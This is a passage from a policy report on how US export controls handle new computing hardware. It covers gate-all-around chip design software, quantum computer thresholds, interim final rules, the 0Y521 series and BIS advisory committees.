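The August 2022 rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022). Its most important item for computing is software for designing chips with gate-all-around transistors. A transistor is a switch, and its gate turns the current on and off. In a gate-all-around transistor, the gate completely surrounds the channel that carries the current. This gives tighter control of the current, which is key to making chips at the 3-nanometre generation and below. BIS expected such chips to run 50 percent faster than those built with older bulk technology.

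The control covers software specially designed to develop gate-all-around chips, either by turning a description of a circuit's logic into the layout a factory needs or by optimising the circuit's power use or timing. When BIS wrote the control, the evidence it could cite was a first test chip. The controls on the other three items took effect at once, but BIS delayed this one by 60 days, to 14 October 2022, and accepted comments for 30 days, because its advisory committees wanted industry input.

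Engineers have to design a chip before anyone can manufacture it, so BIS could reach the new transistor at the start of its development by controlling the design software. The control defines the transistor by its shape, so BIS didn't need to predict how fast the chips would be or set a speed limit that would go out of date as they improved.

Defining a control by transistor shape makes it hard to tell which design tools are covered. BIS acknowledged that exporters might struggle to determine whether a program was "specially designed" for gate-all-around circuits, and asked industry which features would show it. Exporters were therefore subject to the control before BIS had settled how to recognise the software it covered. A definition by shape can also catch the wrong products. When BIS extended controls to gate-all-around production technology in 2024, it had to add a note excluding the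 vertical structures used in some memory chips. As gate-all-around transistors become standard, the 2022 wording will cover more and more ordinary design software, just as a speed threshold covers more ordinary products if it is never raised.

### Quantum computers and their parts

The September 2024 rule went further by setting numerical limits for machines that did not yet exist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) added 18 entries to the list of controlled items and revised nine. These entries cover metal 3D printers, chipmaking equipment and, at greatest length, quantum computers and their components.

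A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1, and computes by applying operations called gates to them. BIS chose to measure these computers by the number of physical qubits that work, are connected to one another and can be fully controlled, and by the average error rate of the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate. This basic gate flips one qubit depending on the state of another.

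The error rate matters because errors accumulate. If a gate fails once in 100 operations, a program of 100 gates runs without error about 37 percent of the time. If it fails once in 10,000, a program of 10,000 gates has the same odds. BIS reasoned that a small machine with excellent gates may be easier to scale up than a larger one with poor gates, and that a rule based only on qubit count would miss the smaller machine.

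A machine with more qubits can tolerate a higher error rate because it can still use techniques that reduce or correct errors. BIS therefore set an error limit that loosens as the number of qubits rises, then levels off at one error in 100 operations at about 2,000 qubits. A machine that falls short on one measure can still come under the control if it does well enough on the other. BIS applied the same idea when it paired TPP with performance density in the chip rules, but the quantum rule included both measures from its first version.

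The lowest qubit count in the control is 34. BIS had determined that a "near-term generation" of quantum computers would have at least that many at the specified error rates, and that this was sophisticated enough to warrant a control. It did not explain why it chose 34 rather than 30 or 50. A large conventional server can store the full state of 34 qubits, which takes 2^34 numbers, or about 275 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, so the threshold does not mark the point where quantum computers overtake conventional ones.

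BIS based its component controls on known engineering obstacles. Many quantum processors operate at a tiny fraction of a degree above absolute zero, with their control electronics some distance away at warmer temperatures. Each added qubit needs more cables, which slow the signals and limit how large the machine can grow. Larger machines will need control chips inside the refrigerator, but conventional chips generally work only down to about −40°C. BIS therefore controlled chips designed to run at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or colder, while companies were still developing them. It also controlled powerful refrigerators, low-noise amplifiers and purified forms of silicon and germanium.

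BIS could anticipate hardware in both cases probably mainly because engineers already agreed on what the next machine would need, even though nobody could yet buy it. The small amount of trade at stake also helped. BIS estimated that the whole 2024 rule would add 800 licence applications, whereas it had expected the main October 2022 licence requirements on advanced chips to add 1,600 a year. It could also draw on discussions with other governments that had been working on the same items.

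Controlling a technology so early can harm the research that produces it. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. More than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and BIS concluded that requiring licences for researchers from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress. It instead let employers share the technology with these researchers under a general licence that requires annual reports, and kept the power to require a licence for any individual. The hardware is under tighter control than the knowledge of how to build it, which is nearly the reverse of section 1758's emphasis.

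The quantum measures could also go out of date, as the chip measures have. A quantum annealer, a machine that settles towards a solution without running a sequence of gates, has no C-NOT error rate to measure. If annealing, or another approach without C-NOT gates, became the more capable one, BIS would need a new measure, because raising or lowering the 34-qubit limit would not help.

### Why the AI chip controls went another way

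The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not use section 1758 for its October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) states that the rule "will not be published as a Section 1758 technology rule" because of the urgent need to counter China's actions and because the section would have required a notice and comment period. That statement appears in the part on chipmaking equipment, but BIS controlled the chips on the same basis, unilaterally and for reasons of "regional stability".

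The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not need the section, because another part of ECRA gives it general authority over exports and section 1762 exempts its rules from the usual requirement of advance notice and comment. BIS still cites both powers, for example in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

BIS's explanation is only partly convincing. In August 2022 it had controlled three section 1758 technologies on the day of publication, without a comment period, and section 1758 itself allows interim controls. In September 2024 it put controls on quantum items into effect at once and took comments afterwards, while citing the section's duty to seek multilateral controls. BIS could probably have used the section in October 2022 as well. A better explanation for not using it may be that dozens of governments had already agreed to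 control the August technologies, while none had agreed to the chip controls, which were certain to be contested. Taking comments in advance would also have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips already on sale, a risk that barely exists for hardware still in development.

Because BIS used its general powers for the chip controls, the section's safeguards did not apply. BIS had no statutory duty to weigh the controls' effect on development in the US or whether they would keep the technology from spreading, and the State Department had no duty to propose them to a multilateral regime. BIS said only that if a regime adopted controls on the chips, it would replace its own controls with those. The early public consultation made little traceable contribution to the controls, although AI had been one of the 14 categories since 2018.

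The control list already had an entry for neural-network chips when BIS wrote the new one, but nobody had kept the old entry's definition up to date. The new entry made the old one redundant, and BIS deleted the old one 23 months later, in September 2024. A procedure for identifying new technologies would not have prevented this, because neural-network chips were already on the list.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its yearly cycle

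The Wassenaar Arrangement is the most important multilateral regime for computing. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), and they settle changes at a plenary meeting each December. The lists have no direct legal force, so each government must write the changes into its own law.

For the four technologies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled in August 2022, the section 1758 label mainly meant faster implementation. All 42 Wassenaar Arrangement states had "reached consensus" on them at the December 2021 plenary, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Multilateral Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Gas Turbine Engine* (2022), and BIS brought the controls into force eight months later. It took 14 months to implement the rest of the 2021 decisions, in a February 2023 rule summarised on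 Justia's *Bureau of Industry and Security February 24, 2023* (2023). The December 2022 decisions took ten months, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) shows.

A government that spots new hardware in January has to wait eleven months for the next plenary, even if every other state agrees at once. The American rule then takes another eight to 14 months, for a total delay of 19 to 25 months. In that time, training compute for the largest AI models would grow 11-fold to 24-fold at the rate Epoch AI estimates. This process is too slow for a chip-speed limit unless the states agree in advance on how the limit should rise, but it may be fast enough for a material or a type of transistor that takes years to reach the market.

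Under the consensus rule, a single member's objection can block a change, and Russia was a founding member. A member that expects to be the target of a control, or that sells the technology in question, can therefore veto it.

No multilateral regime had adopted the quantum controls, so several countries wrote matching controls into their own laws. BIS numbered the new items in a separate "900 series" and required a licence to send them anywhere in the world. It also created an exception, called Implemented Export Controls, that lets exporters ship without a licence to countries that apply equivalent technical limits to the same items. When a licence is needed, BIS presumes approval for a group of close partners, presumes denial for countries such as China, and decides the rest case by case.

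This gives other countries a commercial reason to adopt the same limits, and no country can block another from doing so. BIS can add a country to the exception once its controls are in place, without waiting for a December meeting. But fewer countries take part, so buyers can turn to suppliers outside the group. BIS regards the arrangement as a supplement to the regimes, and the September 2024 rule commits the US to seeking multilateral controls on the same items. If the State Department made its proposal that month, the three-year mark in section 1758 would fall in September 2027.

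The arrangement also makes later revisions harder to coordinate, because each country copied the limits into its own law and has to amend that law separately. If BIS lowered the threshold for quantum computers from 34 qubits to 20 and a partner kept it at 34, BIS would have to either remove the partner from the exception, which would penalise an ally's companies, or let machines with 20 to 33 qubits reach other countries through that partner.

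## Fast US rulemaking: interim final rules, company letters and temporary classifications

BIS has three ways to restrict exports of a new chip quickly. It can publish an interim final rule that takes effect the same day, without warning the companies that sell the chip and before dealing with public comments. It can stop a single company's shipments even sooner with an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence. It can also add temporary entries to the control list, in the 0Y521 series. Slow procedure therefore rarely stops BIS from updating a compute rule. It is harder to turn a measure that officials wrote in a hurry into one that still fits the hardware a few years later.

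### Why BIS can skip notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to publish a proposal, consider public comments and wait at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Section 1762 of ECRA frees BIS from these steps. As codified in *Administrative procedure* (2024), it exempts functions under ECRA from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review, with two exceptions. One of them preserves the right to a hearing for a company that faces a civil penalty, but this right doesn't extend to a company whose product BIS has just restricted.

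BIS also skipped notice and comment before ECRA, relying on the Administrative Procedure Act's exemption for rules that involve a military or foreign affairs function. It used that exemption in its *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations to Add XBS Epoxy System* (2015), which restricted an epoxy that hides sensitive components from X-ray imaging. BIS argued that a delay would let dangerous buyers get the epoxy first, and that companies with advance notice "might have an incentive to either accelerate orders" or export before the control began. After ECRA, BIS no longer had to make this argument, and its *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) simply cites section 1762 of the act.

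For chips already on sale, the risk of stockpiling can be large. BIS took 20 months to finalise its proposed control on peptide synthesisers. If a chipmaker could ship 20,000 accelerators a month to China, buyers there could stockpile 400,000 during a delay of that length. Section 1762 also exempts rules that carry no stockpiling risk, such as a correction that narrows a control.

| | Interim final rule | Is-informed letter | 0Y521 entry |
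|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | BIS decides that a control should not wait for comments | BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a company's exports will reach a restricted use or user | The item gives a significant military or intelligence advantage, or foreign policy reasons justify control |
| Who must agree | Commerce, after consulting State, Defense and Energy | A senior BIS official | Commerce, Defense and State |
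| Time to effect | On publication, or on a later date that BIS sets | When the notice arrives | On publication |
| Duration | No limit | No limit, unless the letter sets one | One year, which BIS can extend |
| Way out | A final rule, or another interim one | Withdrawal, or a published rule that replaces the letter | A permanent entry, or expiry |

### Interim final rules

An interim final rule binds exporters as fully as any other rule, even though the comment process is unfinished. Once officials have settled the text, it can take effect within weeks. They signed the epoxy rule seven days before it took effect and the 2020 rule on geospatial software 20 days before. The Federal Register's *Amendment to the Export Administration Regulations To Add Targets* (2016) shows a 14-day interval for a rule on equipment for making tritium, a form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. These intervals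 exclude drafting and negotiations between departments, which can take much longer.

ECRA sets no deadline for replacing an interim rule with a final one. BIS followed its October 2022 chip rule a year later with another interim final rule. In October 2023, it also issued an interim final rule for controls that the Wassenaar states had agreed to in December 2022, according to the rule's text in the Federal Register.

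The lack of a final version does little harm by itself, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can amend an interim rule as easily as a final one. But BIS makes poorer use of the comments on an interim rule. Under the ordinary procedure, an agency has to answer significant objections before a rule binds anyone, whereas BIS can leave them unanswered while an interim rule is in force. It did so after restricting biosensor systems in March 2013. One commenter warned that the control might be stricter than the State Department's rules on weapons and could discourage academic research. Another thought its wording on related technology might be too broad. BIS responded to both in its *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), 16 months after the rule. By then the control had expired, and BIS called the comments moot.

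Chipmakers can use comments on compute rules to tell BIS that a definition doesn't work. For example, the 2023 density formula is undefined for a chip whose applicable die area is zero. But a chipmaker that benefits from such a gap has no reason to mention it, so BIS depends on competitors and outside engineers, who will not keep commenting if BIS doesn't reply.

### Letters to single companies

The is-informed letter gets its name from the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces. These require a licence when an exporter knows that its goods are going to certain uses, or when BIS informs it of an unacceptable risk that they are. A senior BIS official can give this notice, and the regulations don't require another department to agree. BIS can give the notice orally, but must follow up in writing within two working days.

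BIS can name a product in a letter without defining a category or choosing a threshold, so a letter can cover hardware that the published formula misses. For example, if the maker of the imaginary analog chip argued for a bit length of 4 to stay below the TPP limit of 4,800, BIS could write to the maker and require a licence for that model at once, without settling the bit length. BIS sent letters to chipmakers in 2022, weeks before its first chip rule.

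A BIS letter binds only the company that receives it. If BIS writes to one of two companies that sell similar analog chips, a Chinese customer can order from the other the next day, and that company may not know that BIS objects. BIS could write to both, but only if it knows that both exist, and it is least likely to know about small, new companies.

The secrecy doesn't always last either. A publicly traded company may have to tell investors about a letter that closes a large market. Foreign buyers can read the announcement too, and may then hurry to order from suppliers that have not yet received a letter, the kind of rush BIS tries to prevent by not giving public notice.

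A letter also leaves the published rule unchanged. If BIS relied on letters for several years, the control list would still show 4,800 while a growing number of companies followed limits that their competitors couldn't see. A published rule would fix this, but BIS has no deadline to write one.

### The design of the 0Y521 series

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the 0Y521 series in April 2012 for items that deserve control but fit no existing entry on the Commerce Control List. The Y stands for a letter from A to E that shows the type of item, so 0A521 covers equipment and 0D521 covers software. BIS (2012) modelled the series on a miscellaneous category in the State Department's munitions list and described it as "an empty box to be filled".

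An item qualifies if it provides at least a significant military or intelligence advantage to the United States, or if foreign policy reasons justify a control. The Departments of Defense and State must both agree. BIS then publishes a description of the item in a separate table, and from that day exporters need a licence to send it to any country except Canada. BIS decides each application on its merits. The only standing exception is for shipments to US government agencies, though BIS can add others for a particular item.

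Each entry lasts one year. BIS can extend it by a year, twice, but only if the US has proposed the control to the relevant multilateral regime. After three years, BIS can extend it further only if the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads BIS, determines that doing so serves national security or foreign policy. If BIS does nothing, the item becomes EAR99, the default class for goods that the regulations cover but the control list doesn't name. Most EAR99 goods need no licence.

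In 2011, BIS proposed an absolute limit of three years. Some commenters thought even that was too long, but BIS instead let the Under Secretary grant extensions, reasoning that negotiations with other governments might occasionally take longer. It also refused to allow appeals, because a classification in the series rests on a judgement about military advantage or foreign policy rather than on an item's technical features.

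The headline of the law firm Arent Fox's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs for Emerging Technologies* describes the new series as a way to "Control First, Ponder Later". The phrase is fair, but it fits interim final rules and company letters better, because BIS can leave those in place without ever revisiting them, whereas a 0Y521 entry has an expiry date.

### Geospatial-imagery software, 2020 to 2023

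The best-documented entry in the series covers AI software. On 6 January 2020, BIS restricted software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI model widely used on images, to analyse pictures of the Earth's surface. The description has four parts:

- The user marks examples of an object, such as a truck, in the images through a graphical interface, along with examples of things that are not trucks.
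- The software adjusts the truck examples so that they are alike in scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network on both sets of examples.
- The trained network finds trucks in new images by matching their rotational patterns.

The control applied only to software with all four features. The law firm WSGR advised that a program missing one of them was probably not covered, although separate programs that together had all four probably would be.

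The description also named one network design, the convolutional network. Later in 2020, Google researchers showed that transformers, the design behind large language models, could match convolutional networks at recognising images. Software that trained a transformer to find the same trucks would not have met the description. BIS was presumably concerned with what the software could do, but it had tied the control to a method that transformers began to displace within a year.

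In the 2020 rule, BIS didn't explain what military use it had in mind, or whether the control rested on military advantage or on foreign policy. It wrote only that the software "may provide" a significant advantage, a weaker test than the one it adopted in 2012, under which an item had to provide that advantage. The link to section 1758 was also unclear. Hogan Lovells wrote in *US imposes strict export controls on certain artificial intelligence software* (2020) that the rule did not appear to be tied directly to the work on emerging technologies. Two years later, BIS was calling the software an emerging technology and describing the control as consistent with section 1758.

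The US proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, as the 2012 design required. Because of the pandemic, the Wassenaar states did not formally convene in 2020, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the entry for a year in *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021). Discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, so BIS extended the entry again, to 6 January 2023, in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). Both times, BIS changed only the expiry date and did not update the description.

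BIS seems to have let the entry expire. In June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which lists every 0Y521 entry, still gave 6 January 2023 as the end date, and its last listed amendment was in January 2022. A third extension would have required a determination by the Under Secretary and a published notice. If BIS had moved the software to a permanent entry, it would presumably have deleted the temporary one, as it did for two earlier items. Under the entry's terms, the software therefore became EAR99 after three years.

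The Wassenaar states keep their discussions confidential, so it is unclear whether anyone objected to the proposal or whether time ran out. The last chance for agreement was the December 2022 plenary, and Russia, which can block any change, had invaded Ukraine that February.

### The other uses of the series

BIS has used the series at least five times. There may have been a sixth, because the biosensor software was number 1 among the software entries and the wing-folding software was number 3, but BIS may have skipped number 2.

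| Item | Entry began | Response of the multilateral regime | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosensor systems, with software and technology | March 2013 | Australia Group declined | Expired March 2014 |
| Software and technology for folding aircraft wings | July 2014 | Wassenaar agreed in 2014 | Permanent entries, May 2015 |
| Epoxy that hides components from imaging | November 2015 | Not published | End date of November 2016, with no extension |
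| Targets for producing tritium | August 2016 | Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed in June 2017 | Permanent entry, April 2018 |
| Geospatial-imagery software | January 2020 | No agreement by January 2022 | End date of January 2023, with no further extension |

Only the wing-folding and tritium items received permanent entries, and in both cases a regime agreed to control them within the first year. The wing-folding items were already under the State Department's stricter system for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved them out of that system and held them in the series until Wassenaar agreed.

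The tritium case shows that a temporary entry can expire even when other governments cooperate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, agreed to the US proposal two months before the temporary entry was due to end in August 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Reclassification of Targets for the Production of Tritium* (2018) created the permanent entry only in April 2018, and the table's list of amendments shows no extension in between. The published record therefore shows a gap of almost eight months. BIS wrote in 2018 as if the control had never stopped, and other nuclear export rules may have covered the targets in the meantime.

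By June 2026, the table held only the epoxy and the geospatial software, both past their end dates, so the series controlled nothing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the same two entries in its own copy. In 2014, BIS removed the biosensors about four months after they expired, saying an obsolete entry could confuse readers. The epoxy has stayed in the table for more than nine years past its end date.

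None of the known entries covers a chip, so BIS has apparently never used the series for AI hardware. Instead, it added ordinary, permanent entries for AI chips in October 2022 through an interim final rule.

BIS always meant to use the series sparingly, telling commenters in 2012 that it wanted "a fairly high threshold", and it needs two other departments to agree each time. The licence requirement also can't be limited to particular destinations, as it can in an ordinary entry, so a 0Y521 entry for a popular AI chip would have forced its maker to seek licences for Japan, Britain and Taiwan as well as for China.

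The main reason, though, is probably that the series doesn't let BIS act any faster. In 2012, a commenter asked why BIS wouldn't simply write a permanent entry once it knew enough about an item. BIS answered that it wanted to avoid lengthening a list of about 500 entries, a reason unrelated to speed. Since 2018, section 1762 has let BIS publish a permanent entry that takes effect the same day. The entry doesn't expire, and BIS doesn't have to propose the control to other governments to keep it in force.

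### A new accelerator in the 0Y521 series

The 0Y521 series might still be useful for the imaginary analog chip, which performs 400 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second and has a disputed bit length. A 0Y521 entry doesn't have to use TPP, so BIS wouldn't need to settle the bit length. BIS would still have to persuade Defense and State that the chip offered a significant military advantage or that foreign policy required a control, and then describe the chip in words.

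BIS can describe an item by model number, as some ordinary entries already do. This would be quick and exact, but the maker could change a minor component and sell the chip under a new number. BIS prefers a broader description, which it drafts with help from its advisory committees. It might choose "integrated circuits that multiply by passing current through memory cells, at 100 trillion multiply-accumulate steps per second or more". The maker could then avoid the limit by splitting the design into five chips of 80 trillion each. The description also wouldn't cover a chip that did the same multiplication with light instead of current. BIS could close both gaps with better wording, but only if it foresaw them, and each added condition gives designers another feature to leave out, as in the geospatial entry.

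The limit would also become outdated. Suppose BIS published the entry in February 2027 and analog chips then improved threefold every two years, about the rate for server processors. By 2030 they would be roughly five times as fast, and the successor to an ordinary chip of 20 trillion steps per second, well under the limit in 2027, would exceed it. BIS could change the description at each renewal, though it didn't for the geospatial software.

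The other states would have less than three years to agree. With both extensions, an entry from February 2027 would last until February 2030, spanning the Wassenaar plenaries of December 2027, 2028 and 2029. But BIS would still have to implement the decision, which took about five months for the wing-folding items and as long as 14 months for others. Even if it took only five months, BIS would implement an agreement from December 2029 in May 2030, three months after the entry expired. In practice, the other states would therefore have to agree by the end of 2028, unless the Under Secretary granted a further extension.

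If no other state followed, the US could still keep the entry for the full three years, because the extensions depend on the US making a proposal, not on anyone accepting it. The control would work as long as the chip came only from American companies or relied on American technology. If a foreign company could make an equivalent without American technology, Chinese buyers would buy from it, and the American maker would still need a licence to sell to customers in Germany.

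BIS would then have to let the entry expire, ask the Under Secretary for more time, or write a permanent control without partners. It let the biosensor entry expire after the Australia Group declined to act, but it would probably write a permanent entry for an accelerator that mattered for AI, because it has kept unilateral controls on conventional AI chips since 2022. It could have written that entry in February 2027 through an interim final rule, and limited the licence requirement to the countries it was worried about.

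## Who spots the hardware change: advisory committees, expert panels and horizon-scanning units

BIS cannot restrict the imaginary analog chip until someone tells an official that the chip exists and that the TPP formula misjudges it. The United States relies on committees of industry engineers and an analytical division inside BIS to spot such chips, while the EU relies on a panel of independent experts. The American bodies are better placed to learn about new hardware early, but BIS has no duty to answer them. The European Commission must respond within two weeks when its panel sends a formal alert about a particular model or asks for a developer's documents, but neither an alert nor a request can change the compute threshold.

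| Body | Information it receives | Who sits on it | What it produces | Duty to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (US) | Commerce Department data and members' own knowledge | Up to 60 people from industry and government | Advice on specifications and control-list changes | None |
| Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (US) | Members' own knowledge and highly classified material | Up to 50 people with top-level security clearances | Advice on technology five and ten years ahead | BIS must draw on the advice but need not reply |
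| Emerging Technology Division (US) | Intelligence, trade data and industry contacts | BIS staff | Assessments, and help with designing controls | None |
| Scientific panel (EU) | Documents the Commission obtains from developers, and hearings | 60 independent experts | Opinions, and alerts about models | The Commission's AI Office must decide on an alert or a request for documents within two weeks |

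### The committees that advise on chip parameters

The technical advisory committees of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) bring together officials and people from companies that make controlled goods. They advise the Commerce Department on "the technical parameters for export controls", according to BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)*. For AI chips, these parameters include the limit on total processing performance (TPP). Each committee meets about four times a year. Members must be US citizens, receive no pay and serve for at most four years in a row.

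Two of the committees matter most for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2025) covers technical specifications, revisions of the Commerce Control List and the availability of similar products from foreign suppliers. The Information Systems committee is the natural place to report that an existing chip limit no longer works. The Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee, which ECRA requires, looks for technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years.

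BIS spends very little on its information systems and emerging technology advisory committees, budgeting $53,182 a year for the first and $27,498 for the second. Each sum includes 0.3 of a person-year of staff support.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026) requires members to have a top-secret clearance or the Energy Department's equivalent. With that clearance, an engineer can compare intelligence on Chinese chips with what American companies are planning. But the requirement also narrows the choice of members, since an engineer at a startup that designs analog chips probably has no such clearance. The citizenship rule also excludes the foreign engineers American research relies on heavily. People still waiting for clearance can take part only in work at their current clearance level. The information systems committee requires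 only that its members be able to qualify for a secret clearance or whatever level their work needs.

Congress also exempted the emerging technology committee from much of the law that opens federal advisory committees to the public, including the provisions on records and transcripts. The information systems committee has no such exemption, so the public can inspect its records, subject to the usual limits of freedom-of-information law. An outsider could therefore find out, in principle, whether the information systems committee had warned BIS about an outdated formula, but it would be much harder to find out whether the emerging technology committee had.

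In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting the public sessions of its advisory committees. Officials, former officials and industry representatives said this endangered an important channel for feedback on new rules, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). BIS has not closed the meetings altogether, and its notice for the emerging technology committee's meeting of 2 June 2026 invited the public to an open session, in person or online.

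Committee advice has had some effect on computing controls. BIS delayed its 2022 control on gate-all-around design software and opened the wording to comment because the committees wanted input from industry, but it kept its definition of the transistor. The old control-list entry for neural-network chips is a less encouraging example. Its definition stayed out of date until BIS wrote a new entry in 2022, although revising the list is part of the information systems committee's job. Either the committee didn't raise the problem or BIS didn't act on it.

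Both charters describe a committee that functions "solely" as an advisory body and reports through an assistant secretary to the head of BIS. The chair writes an annual report that includes the committee's recommendations, but BIS doesn't have to accept them, respond to them or explain why it rejected any.

The information systems committee may no longer be active. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) showed six committees on its 2025 calendar, then cancelled all seven meetings scheduled from mid-October to December, including one of the information systems committee. A government shutdown that ended on 12 November probably explains most of the cancellations, though not the one in December. In late November 2026, BIS's committee page listed only the emerging technology committee and a new one on deregulation and simplification, and showed no upcoming meetings. BIS gave no reason for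 leaving out the information systems committee, whose charter runs until June 2027 unless the government ends it early.

If the committee has gone, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has lost the body whose remit best fits keeping chip limits up to date. BIS now says its emerging technology committee covers every category on the control list, so that committee could take over some of the work. But its purpose is still to identify emerging and foundational technologies, whereas the H100 and its successors are familiar products that have outgrown the limits meant for them. The Deregulation and Simplification Technical Advisory Committee (DASTAC) is to advise on simpler procedures and better compliance. In August 2026, it still had "Coming soon" in place of a description and a list of members.

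Bennet (2026) reported in June, in *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*, that the bill would provide for the formation of technical advisory committees. A duty to publish a reply to each recommendation would probably do more for compute rules than new committees alone, since the existing committees already covered the right subjects.

### The Emerging Technology Division

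The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also has its own analysts. Its *Emerging Technology Division* describes a unit that identifies technologies under section 1758 and assesses how mature they are, how far the US leads and who supplies the parts. The unit uses intelligence from all sources, global trade data and contacts with industry through the emerging technology committee.

Trade data are a late signal because they record goods that have already crossed a border. To learn about a chip still in design, the division needs either intelligence or someone from the company. The committee is therefore more important to the division than one would expect from its budget.

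The division also assesses foreign availability, meaning whether a buyer could get a comparable item from a supplier outside US control. A new foreign chip can make a compute rule out of date. Suppose BIS restricts chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and a Chinese company begins selling one that scores 6,000. American companies then lose sales of chips scoring between 4,800 and 6,000, while the rule affects Chinese buyers less the more chips the Chinese company can make. If buyers want a million chips a year and the company can make 50,000, the control still denies them most of what they want. The information systems committee's charter therefore covers both the quantity and the quality of what foreign companies offer. American chipmakers have an interest in finding that foreign chips are plentiful and good, so BIS needs its own figures to check their claims.

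The division publishes a list of the controls it credits to section 1758. The list has 46 items that BIS controlled together with a multilateral regime, 24 of them chemicals, and one that BIS controlled alone. BIS dates the first five to May 2019, a year before the chemicals. Of the 46, 36 date from 2019 and 2020 and ten from later years. The most recent is the peptide synthesiser control of December 2024, although BIS has updated the page since August 2026.

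For computing, the list includes the gate-all-around design software and software used to prepare the patterns for the most advanced chipmaking machines. It omits AI accelerators because BIS controlled those under its general powers. It also omits the quantum computer controls of September 2024, although BIS cited section 1758 when it issued them, possibly because the list has headings only for unilateral controls and those agreed in a regime. Several countries adopted the quantum controls in parallel, so they fit neither heading. The only unilateral item is the geospatial-imagery software, and BIS confirms there that its temporary entry expired in January 2023 without consensus at Wassenaar.

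The same page reproduces 14 priority fields from an August 2026 national strategy, including "future computing technologies" and "semiconductors and microelectronics". An analog accelerator falls within both, but the fields are too broad to help BIS decide which chip to examine or what to measure.

### Whether BIS has the staff to follow up

Somebody at BIS has to turn a warning into a formula, and the same part of the agency also handles licences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined its resources at the request of the Senate's Democratic leader. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), BIS's funded posts rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024. Very few of the extra 182 went to the people who write and administer export controls:

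| Part of BIS | Posts in 2013 | Posts in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration, which develops rules and reviews licences | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| All of BIS | 403 | 585 |

More than half of the growth, 104 posts, went to a new office that protects American communications and technology supply chains from foreign adversaries. Its work includes a ban on certain Chinese and Russian parts in connected cars.

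The number of licence applications that BIS processed rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023, or from about 114 to about 174 per post in Export Administration. These figures somewhat exaggerate the extra burden, because requests to classify a product fell by a third and reviews of which agency has jurisdiction over a product fell by 84 percent. The combined number of licence applications, classification requests, jurisdiction reviews and rulings on whether a licence is needed rose by 34 percent. These counts also don't reflect how difficult each application is. An application to export AI chips to a Chinese data centre presumably takes much longer to review than one for a hunting rifle scope.

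The number of posts at BIS has stayed flat, but staffing has changed somewhat. BIS used emergency Ukraine funding to create temporary jobs, and later moved 30 of those hires into vacant permanent posts in Export Administration. Across BIS, 52 posts, about 9 percent of the total, were still empty at the end of fiscal year 2024. GAO's figures don't separate engineers who could judge an analog chip from other staff. BIS identified a need for more technical experts in March 2024, but did not give GAO the model behind its estimate.

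BIS also had no long-term plan for how many people it would need. It last made one in 2016, for the years 2018 to 2022, but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. Officials couldn't tell GAO whether anyone had used the plan after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left. They said that unpredictable funding discouraged them from planning beyond the next annual request. That is understandable for an agency that depends on Congress, but chips take years to design, and BIS would need to start recruiting specialists in a field such as photonic computing before photonic chips go on sale.

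GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan and made three recommendations on how BIS shares information and consults with other departments. Commerce agreed with all four but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists them as open. GAO can ask again and tell Congress, but it cannot make Commerce comply. The advisory committees have even less leverage, since much of their work is confidential.

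Congress requires regular reports on section 1758, but they have been irregular. BIS had provided ten since 2018 by the time of GAO's review, compared with about thirteen if it had reported every 180 days through June 2025.

### The EU's scientific panel

The AI Act set up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) contains the detailed rules. The panel can have up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They may not work for or contract with a provider of AI systems or models in a way that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are public. The Commission pays them for tasks the AI Office requests.

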